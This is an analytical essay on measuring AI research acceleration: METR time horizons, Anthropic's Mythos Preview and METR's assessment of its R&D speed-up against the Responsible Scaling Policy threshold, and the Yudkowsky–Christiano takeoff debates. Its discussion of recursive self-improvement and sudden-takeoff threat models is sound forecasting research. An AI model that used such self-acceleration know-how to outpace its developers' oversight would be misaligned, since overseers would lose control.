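The 133-fold gap compares OpenAI's internal figure with Naam's extrapolation from METR's measurements. In November, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50 per cent success. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Opus 4.6, the 80 per cent horizon is about a tenth of that, or 2.7 hours, which is about 13 times OpenAI's figure. Most of the gap therefore lies between METR's measurements and Naam's extrapolation. That still counts against forecasters who rely on such extrapolations, and they are among Naam's main targets.

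The task times may also not be comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project. Witkin notes that METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster on code they knew. If OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own researchers would need, a task listed at 12 minutes might take an outsider between 1 and 3.6 hours. That correction alone would cut the 33-fold gap to roughly twofold to sevenfold, and the 13-fold gap to less than threefold, possibly removing it.

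Finally, some real requests are impossible for anyone to complete, an objection that Naam's critics have raised. An 80 per cent threshold is very sensitive to these requests. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 89 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, which would cut a horizon like that of Opus 4.6 to about a third of its length. If more than a fifth are impossible, no agent can reach 80 per cent, however short the tasks.

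A hard category has a similar effect. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed about 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If requests were split evenly between the two, the overall success rate would be about 52 per cent. The agents did worse on the coding tasks, so the label "coding" does not guarantee good results.

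Udinmwen also reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Together with their 80 per cent horizon of 12 minutes, this implies a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours, with success falling as tasks get longer almost exactly as gradually as in METR's curve for Opus 4.6. The same agents may therefore be described as reliable for only 12 minutes of work or as able to complete nearly half of multi-hour research tasks.

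In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the other two claims because it concerns what the system can do under human direction, not what it succeeds at four times out of five.

Naam's figures are more relevant to a manager who wants to hand over work without checking it closely. That manager needs high reliability, pays for the time of people who know the project, and has to deal with badly specified requests. These are reasons to measure something other than what METR measured, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

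Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Slow contractors can't explain the slower growth, since a constant error wouldn't change the slope. But at METR's latest rate, the horizon would double only about 1.1 times in four months, and a change in the mix of requests could easily hide that much growth.

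OpenAI's September post gives some reason to suspect such a change, because it describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If people hand over harder two-hour jobs as the agents improve, the success rate on two-hour jobs will understate the improvement. OpenAI could settle this by keeping a sample of June's requests and running October's agents on them.

### Flat, late or starting lower

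A category that trails coding could be making no progress, following the same path later, or improving at the same rate from a lower start. The last two look identical on a logarithmic chart as long as the trend is straight. Even Naam's 33-fold gap would be a delay of only about 18 months at METR's latest rate. The two can be told apart when the leading trend bends, because a category that is following later should also bend, some time afterwards.

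Jaffe and Sherburn provide the best direct evidence for a lower start. They hid the scoring rule on four of their problems, so the models had to work out what counted as progress.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Between the two models, the multiplier doubled 3.0 times with the score visible and 3.2 times with it hidden. Hiding the score lowered the multiplier by the equivalent of about three or four months of progress at the recent rate, but the rate itself stayed much the same. The uncertainty is large because the comparison covers only four problems and two models. Working with a hidden score is also less difficult than having to choose the problem.

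The bend in *TasteVal*'s compute multiplier came about 15 months after the first reasoning models, as one would expect if the same change had reached experimental judgement later. But the final scores show no clear bend, which makes that explanation doubtful. Ratings for designing tests for METR also rose within a year, but nobody can yet say how steeply.

Choosing research ideas seems the most likely category to show flat progress. In *IdeaTaste*, models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models did, even though the later ones might have seen the human work in their training data. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap with human researchers. However, the benchmark measures agreement with what people chose to pursue, so a newer model with better but different ideas could score lower.

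## Judging the claim that Anthropic's models jumped ahead of trend in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend of its predecessors on the company's own index. In November METR, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's records and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Analysts have since interpreted the scores as a single leap, as one company catching up with another, and as the start of AI speeding up its own development. Each interpretation depends on which models an analyst plots and what they count as the old trend.

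### Five months ahead, or more than eight months in two

The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it published a trend line through the eight models that had set company records up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, and Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was 1.0 point above it, which is within the error bars. In time, Mythos Preview's lead comes to

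$$\frac{5.8}{13.6} \times 12 \approx 5.1 \text{ months}$$

and Opus 4.7's to less than one month.

Another analyst took the figures Anthropic had published with Mythos Preview itself and arrived at 8.6 months of progress in two. Anthropic had fitted two lines to its models and tried two places for the break between them:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
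| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, and two months at 4.28 times the old pace is 8.6 months of progress. The 5.1-month figure is lower mostly because it measures how far ahead of trend the model was, which excludes the two months that had passed. Subtracting those from 8.6 leaves 6.6, and the remaining month and a half comes from the different trend lines. The analyst also read the rise off Anthropic's chart as about eight points, or six months' worth of progress, but wasn't sure that reading was accurate.

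The ratio of 4.28 describes the event less reliably than the lead over the trend does, because the ratio divides by a very short time. If Anthropic had announced the model one month later with the same score, the ratio would have fallen to about 2.9, while the lead would have shrunk by only a month.

### Explanations for Mythos Preview

The simplest explanation for the jump is that Mythos is a bigger model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as large. An unusually large training run brings forward gains that would have come later, but a company can't keep enlarging its runs that fast, so progress should then return to its old slope. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation well because it came out at almost the same time, belonged to the smaller family and was on trend. However,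 Ryan Greenblatt guesses that training Mythos took about $10^{27}$ operations, which is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict. The run may still have been large for Anthropic.

Todd also thought the most likely explanations were the larger training run, a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Outside estimates had placed Mythos Preview on trend for Epoch AI's index, and Todd supposed that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic tasks. A reader commented that both charts used Anthropic's scores. Ramez Naam, who made the second chart, had only converted them so that he could include models from OpenAI and Google. The contrast between "six months of progress in two" and "on trend" therefore came from the comparison group. Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier Claude models but about where one would expect the best model from any company to be.

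That conversion is uncertain. Todd had heard that Anthropic set its scale incorrectly, giving 130 to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI does, which made its scores too high. Shifting or stretching the whole scale can't produce a jump among Anthropic's own models, because it changes the trend and the new score together. But the error would matter when comparing them with rivals' models, and correcting it would put Mythos Preview even closer to the industry's trend.

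Internal benchmarks are harder to rule out as a cause. A developer can aim its training at the tests it uses every day, and nobody outside Anthropic can check most of the tests in the AECI. If Anthropic trained this way, the index would exaggerate Mythos Preview's general ability, although users might still notice a real gain on work that resembles the tests.

The last explanation, AI-assisted research, would matter most, and in April it was the weakest. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It also asked its technical staff in an informal Slack poll how much Mythos Preview had raised their productivity, and the geometric mean of 130 replies was about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would make Anthropic indifferent between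 having the AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

Even a real fourfold gain in labour would not make progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The overall speed-up can be modelled as $u^{\epsilon}$, where $u$ is the gain in labour and $\epsilon$ measures how strongly progress depends on it. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the gain its staff had reported, or roughly a 40-fold gain, which implies that $\epsilon$ is about 0.19. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.75 times, which implies about 0.4.

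| Researchers' speed-up | Overall, with Anthropic's figure | Overall, with Greenblatt's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 times | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 40 times | 2.0 | 4.4 |

Greenblatt estimated the labour gain at 1.6 times, which is the first row of the table. The models that could have helped build Mythos Preview were also older. In February, staff had put the median gain from Opus 4.6 at 2 times, which would speed up progress by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. That speedup is far too small to fit seven or eight months of progress into two.

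### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In April, one model was above the trend line, so nobody could tell a one-time jump from a change in the slope. By the autumn, several more models were above it, including some that Anthropic had not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on both released and unreleased models.

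METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

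METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

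The public part of the argument rests mainly on the AECI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered the redacted evidence and judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

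When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. The AECI may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the rivals' scores make earlier progress look faster than it was and 1.4 is too low. Testing old and new models from several companies on new tasks that no developer had trained for would help distinguish between these explanations.

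The dates on the chart also affect the slope. Brinsa explains that METR dated a model Anthropic never released by the day most employees could first use it. That is sensible if the released models are dated the same way. But if they were dated by public release, and the newest internal model reached staff two months before it would have reached customers, this difference alone would make a year of ordinary progress seem to have taken ten months, an apparent speed-up of 1.2 times.

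### A jump, a steeper slope or both

On METR's chart, Anthropic's recent models rise by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A year at the new rate therefore put the company's best model about 14 points above the old trend. A single jump could have produced the same total gain. The table shows the points gained since October 2025 under three possible histories, with the jumps sized so that each history reaches 29 points after a year.

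| History | April 2026, just after Mythos Preview | October 2026 | October 2027, if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope from October 2025 | 14.5 | 29 | 58 |
| Jump in April, then the old slope | 21.5 | 29 | 44 |
| Smaller jump in April, then 1.63 times the old slope | 17 | 29 | 53 |

"Two years of progress in one" describes all three equally well. But by October 2027, the first would be 14 points ahead of the second, which is nearly a year of progress at the old rate.

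A jump alone now seems unlikely to explain the lead, because it would have to be about 14 points and Mythos Preview was only 5.8 points above Anthropic's line. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's estimate of the earlier slope changed from 15.7 in one publication to 13.6 in the next. Even so, more than half of the lead seems to have come from later models.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering which models the chart includes. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only public models, one can argue that progress jumped at Mythos Preview and that its rate did not otherwise change, but the unreleased models contradict this.

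Those extra points provide less independent evidence than they seem to. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, a gap equal to about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Each internal model and its public counterpart are probably versions of the same underlying model. Two such points help confirm the score at that date but provide little evidence about the rate of progress.

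The third row of the table uses the slope from one of dprkay's fits, which combines a jump at Mythos with progress 1.63 times as fast afterwards. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, raises the factor to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. For anyone worried about speed, that would be worse than a constant twofold pace, because the pace would be rising.

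Grouping the models by size gives evidence both for and against a general speed-up in Anthropic's research. Such a speed-up should have lifted both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 was on the old trend when Mythos Preview was far above it. Yet when dprkay left out the Mythos models, the rest rose by almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. They can't continue at that rate for long without overtaking the larger models. A likely cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. The jump would then reach the smaller models some months late, and an analyst who charts only Opus models would mistake it for an acceleration. dprkay considers this only part of the answer, because Opus 5.5 had come close to the Mythos line.

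### One company's trend and the whole field's

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread whose later comments discuss METR's assessment, separates the public ECI by company. In that breakdown, the industry's 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI, with no sign of one in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. So OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, rather than the whole field doubling its pace twice.

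Suppose Company A gains 8 points a year, and then 16 a year from 2024. Company B gains 10 a year, and then 20 a year from late 2025, when it is 3 points behind A. B catches up in nine months and then leads. B's pace has doubled, but the frontier's has risen by only 25 per cent, from 16 points a year to 20. Someone who tracks B will therefore report a much larger acceleration than someone who tracks the frontier. METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers differ in the same direction.

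According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI and Anthropic followed similar trends. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company's trend broke and was again faster after both had broken, so it caught up and took the lead. The scores behind this account are sparse and noisy.

nostalgebraist goes on to ask why Anthropic's break shouldn't be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year later than it did at OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. The timing is a difficulty for this explanation, since Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend changed. One would have to suppose that Anthropic increased this kind of training on a large scale only months afterwards. That is quite possible, and the redacted evidence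 may well bear on it.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about how the speed-up began. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR disagrees with nostalgebraist about what keeps the pace high now. A one-time gain from a new training method should make the AECI trend line steeper but still straight. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep bending upwards as the assistants improve. The AECI record since October 2025 is too short and too noisy to show which is happening.

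### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain, and Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

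Cotra works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace overall. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. Let $s$ be the share that used to come from algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor $x$ such that

$$s\,x + (1-s) = 2$$

If $s$ is a half, $x$ is 3; if $s$ is two-thirds, $x$ is 2.5. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by $x^2$, or between four and nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new one takes more work.

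Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, so the two numbers agree surprisingly well. But the first number depends on the assumption that AI caused the speed-up, and the second is a kind of evidence METR has distrusted before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that readers could learn little about the level of risk from its staff survey, given the small sample, the way the questions were framed and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Even if a survey accurately showed a twelvefold gain, the overall speed-up could be below or above two, because the third row of the earlier table puts it at 1.6 on Anthropic's April assumptions and 2.7 on Greenblatt's.

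Code output is a more objective measure, though further removed from research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable and concise as before, but AI-written code may well be wordier. Kwa also notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

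OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt the claim. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so its researchers should be getting a similar boost. Their use of AI had risen about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had also climbed steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is a fair objection to inferring faster research from more code. It doesn't show that research was flat, because the supply of GPUs may limit the number of experiments, and researchers learn more from well-chosen ones. The *TasteVal* results suggest that AI got much better at choosing experiments over the same year.

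### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, makes this measurement part of a formal test. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if two conditions hold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing that research, rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

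Anthropic has moved closer to saying that it meets the threshold. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than twofold. It was less certain in a private version of the same risk report, which Brinsa describes. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower but could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". By early November Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and its filing for investors warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's findings when the Associated Press asked.

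METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning. Cotra concludes from the policy and the assessment together that the threshold has probably been crossed.

We can't tell from the published numbers whether the pace of progress doubled, because some put the increase above a factor of two and others below. Recent progress is 29 points a year, so the pace has doubled only if the old rate was 14.5 or less. Anthropic's line of 13.6 gives a factor of 2.1, while the 15.7 from its earlier fit gives 1.8. The policy also specifies the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR's factor of 1.9 compares recent progress with the average over 19 months. If progress was faster for part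 of those months, and for long enough to count as sustained, the factor is lower. For example, a sustained rate of 18 points a year would reduce it to 1.6.

The condition about AI's role is easier to meet, because the speed-up only has to be plausibly attributable to AI. On METR's central figures, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by only about 1.7, but the speed-up can still count if hiring or a new training method contributed to it.

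The tasks matter as much as the baseline. The policy refers to overall capabilities, but METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, most of which a computer can score. Suppose that judgement and other hard-to-check work had improved only 1.3 times as fast as before, and that Anthropic gave it half the weight. Overall progress would then be 1.6 times the old rate, still some way below the threshold, even if all of METR's figures were right.

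## Takeoff disputes that turned on which task was tracked

People disagreed about which tasks to count long before Anthropic set its threshold. Those arguing about takeoff have often tracked different measures of the same events. The most fully recorded arguments are between Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected a sudden takeoff, and two people who didn't.

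In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought AI would change the world gradually, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions had, with people building on one another's inventions over decades or centuries. Ten years later Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended a faster, quantified version of the gradual view.

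### Christiano's test based on world output

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build slightly worse AI, because that is easier, and that this earlier AI would itself transform the world. He therefore predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Growth would then average about 19 per cent a year over those four years before it reached 100 per cent. In a fast takeoff, growth would go from today's rate of about 3 per cent to something like 3,000 per cent without a period at around 30 per cent.

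Christiano called his prediction a slow takeoff, but he expected a gap of years, which Nick Bostrom would have called moderate. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts cites, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected to using world output as the measure. He expected it to keep growing at its usual rate until AI abruptly ended the world, because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier AI out of most of the economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little for patients if approval still takes years. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment face fewer such obstacles, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

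Even without regulation, output can be a poor guide to whether AI itself improved suddenly. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* separates AI's contribution to the economy from everything else's, and points out that AI may have little effect on the total until it is almost transformative. For example, if AI supplies 0.1 per cent of world output and the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, doubling AI's output in a year would add only about 0.1 percentage points to total growth.

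| Yearly growth of AI's output | First four-year doubling ends | First one-year doubling begins | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | After 6.2 years | After 6.4 years | Slow, just |
| Fivefold | After 4.2 years | After 3.7 years | Fast |

AI's output grows along a smooth exponential in both rows, and the test gives different results because one exponential is steeper. People disagree about the facts when they disagree about how much regulation will slow AI, but predicting whether the technology will jump requires a different measure.

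### Whether anyone can find the smooth curve in advance

Yudkowsky objected more broadly that some measure always changes smoothly, but it may not be the one that matters. For example, shortly before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one. Such a predecessor is easy to find in hindsight, but it produced hardly any power.

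In a nuclear chain reaction, a small step in one measure can produce a leap in another. If each generation of neutrons is $k$ times as large as the last, their number changes by a factor of $k^n$ after $n$ generations. Raising $k$ from 0.999 to 1.001 is an increase of only 0.2 per cent, but over 10,000 generations the lower value reduces the neutrons to about 0.005 per cent of their original number, while the higher value multiplies them about 22,000-fold.

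Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI would have a threshold like this. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI might have one. He also argued that a predecessor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the impact. He cited chimpanzees, which share most of the biology of the human brain but have far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world.

Christiano answered that valuable tasks attract effort, which makes progress on them smoother. When many people compete to improve something, they use up the easy gains, so a large improvement becomes hard to find. Evolution wasn't selecting apes for the ability to build technology, so that ability could improve suddenly when it appeared. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more steadily. The historical record gives this some support. Most of the jumps that AI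 Impacts found were in particular features rather than in how well a product served its main purpose, although features are also easier to measure.

The argument allows for jumps in neglected areas. Christiano also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world had spent \$100 billion on research in total and then spent \$1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky replied that a field can be crowded even when very few people are working on the approach that matters. Before 1903, people spent vast sums on transport but very little on anything like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Whether AI research is crowded therefore depends on what counts as AI research, so the choice of category matters for spending as it does for test scores. Trillions of dollars for AI in general would make a leap less likely only if enough of the money went to the approach that ended up working.

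In a later conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger asked why it should matter that most innovations have little impact. Whether some undiscovered algorithm could do science as well as people without much computing power is a fact about the physical world, and historical averages can't settle it. Christiano's stronger argument is that many people searching for such an algorithm would probably find a worse version first.

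### What is continuous in what

The two sides can both be right if ideas arrive suddenly but performance improves gradually, as with sorting. To put a million records in order, a simple method called insertion sort takes on the order of a trillion steps, while merge sort takes about 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer. John von Neumann wrote down a merge sort for computers in 1945, but it didn't suddenly make sorting 50,000 times faster, because a machine for merging stacks of punched cards already existed in 1938 and the US census had used a different fast method in 1890.

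An idea usually needs money, work and further ideas before it performs well, and the first version is often poor. For general AI, the question is whether the decisive idea would work badly at first, and for long enough that anyone could react.

Researchers' incentives can also make progress on a benchmark look smoother than progress in the underlying technology. Batch normalisation, a 2015 technique for stabilising neural network training, became so important that many image models would perform much worse without it. Yet the paper that introduced it reduced the record error on ImageNet only from 4.94 to 4.82 per cent. One explanation is that researchers have much more reason to beat the record than to beat it by a wide margin, so they stop tuning once they are ahead.

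This resembles Christiano's argument but has a different implication. If competition has used up the easy gains, large jumps are rare because they are hard to make, but if researchers stop once they beat the record, larger untried jumps may be available. A company close to general AI, or a government working in secret, would have strong reason to continue past the record. Smooth progress on a benchmark today is therefore weak evidence about the last steps before general AI, unless one knows which explanation is right.

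The reply is that a mature technology has few large improvements left to find, whatever the incentives. The first aeroplanes were a large advance, but airliners now improve by small amounts each year. If general AI comes from enlarging and refining today's methods, developers will be competing for small improvements until it arrives. But it may arrive suddenly if it needs a new method, because progress is uneven early in a method's development. This disagreement is about how general AI will be built, so choosing a better benchmark won't resolve it.

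### AlphaGo and the category "beats the best humans"

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind had said that people thought beating a professional was at least a decade away. Anyone tracking whether a computer could beat the best humans saw the answer change from no to yes within months.

Christiano and colleagues tried to measure the jump in playing strength. Christiano used stones, a unit based on Go's handicap system, and estimated that programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. He put the early AlphaGo of 2015 four or five stones above the best programs of 2012, and the best humans one or two stones above that version of AlphaGo. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up with the best humans between about 2017 and 2019, so AlphaGo's victory came only one to three years early.

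The larger jump came afterwards. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that the discussion calls AlphaZero, was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. Elo ratings are based on the results of games, and Christiano put the earlier trend at about 200 points a year. The advance was therefore worth

$$\frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years}$$

beyond the five years that had passed. Better hardware explained at least two years of this, and testing a program against versions of itself tends to exaggerate its gains. Christiano's best guess after weighing everything was still about ten years, the smallest jump that AI Impacts would count. The event that made headlines was close to trend, and the real leap happened once the program was already winning.

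Yudkowsky suspected that stones were a "hindsightful metric", chosen because they made the result look predictable. The suspicion was reasonable, but Christiano's graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky also called Elo the obvious measure, and working through the Elo figures led Christiano to raise his estimate from about five years to about ten. Once they agreed on a scale, they disagreed much less about the size of the jump.

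Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what AlphaGo's jump meant for AI in general. Christiano attributed it to a change in effort, since individual programmers had set the earlier records and a large laboratory set the later ones. He thought such a jump couldn't happen in a field where companies were already spending heavily. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo showed that a small team can still pull far ahead by combining known techniques in a way nobody else has tried.

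### GPT-3 and the gap between prediction and ability

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion of takeoff, Matthew Barnett plotted results on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well models predict text. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend.

The writer Gwern replied that this number had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. People were impressed because the model could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Gwern challenged Barnett to find anyone who had said in 2018 how large a model would need to be to do that.

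Barnett and Gwern were following two quantities linked by a curve that nobody had measured. Let $L$ be the model's prediction loss and $A$ its score on some task, with $A = g(L)$. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g'(L)\,\frac{dL}{dt}$$

Even if loss falls steadily, the task score jumps wherever $g$ is steep. A forecaster in 2018 could extend the line for $L$ but could not know where the steep parts of $g$ were. Yudkowsky said that someone could have used the smooth line to predict the jumps if they had already watched the same thing happen on a few other planets.

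The gap in size between the two models made the problem worse. Edouard Harris, another commenter, observed that one large increase in scale can move a model halfway up an S-curve.

Barnett also objected, fairly, that he knew of nobody on Christiano's side who had predicted that GPT-3 would lack these abilities, so their appearance didn't refute the gradual view. Christiano offered to forecast any benchmark or income figure Yudkowsky named, and objected that without one there was nothing to test. Yudkowsky thought the changes that mattered were hard to define even after they had happened.

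Most of this dispute was about which category of task to track. Barnett was right that GPT-3 was close to trend in predicting text, but this gave little warning of what it could do, as Gwern correctly argued. The remaining empirical question was how well loss predicts performance on particular tasks, and the later studies described above found that this varies a great deal between tasks.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

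Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to make predictions in advance instead of interpreting events afterwards. They considered betting on whether income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would grow smoothly, as Christiano expected. But if programmers were slow to adopt the model, income could grow smoothly even after a jump in ability, and competition between companies could keep income low even if the model became much more valuable. Both problems would have made the bet unfair to Yudkowsky, who would have won only if income rose in jumps.

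They eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. An AI built before the contest had to score well enough for a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of an existing proposal, the IMO Grand Challenge. They had both dropped its requirement to publish the AI's code.

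Christiano made a separate prediction about the hardest problem, normally problem 6. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra.

| Prediction for 2022–2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI earns a gold-medal score | 8% | 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
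| An AI solves the designated hardest problem | 4% | No forecast | No |

Christiano initially put the chance of an AI winning gold at less than 4 per cent. He doubled his estimate after looking through past contests, because solving four problems was enough for gold in some years and an AI would have four chances at a lucky set of problems. Yudkowsky originally said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16 per cent.

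Yudkowsky and Christiano staked only credibility, measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$ bit. If none did, Christiano would gain $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about an eighth of a bit, because both thought that outcome likely.

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points, one short of gold, though some of the solutions took far longer than the contest allows. They solved problem 6, which was the hardest for the human contestants. But because problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, and the systems did not solve it.

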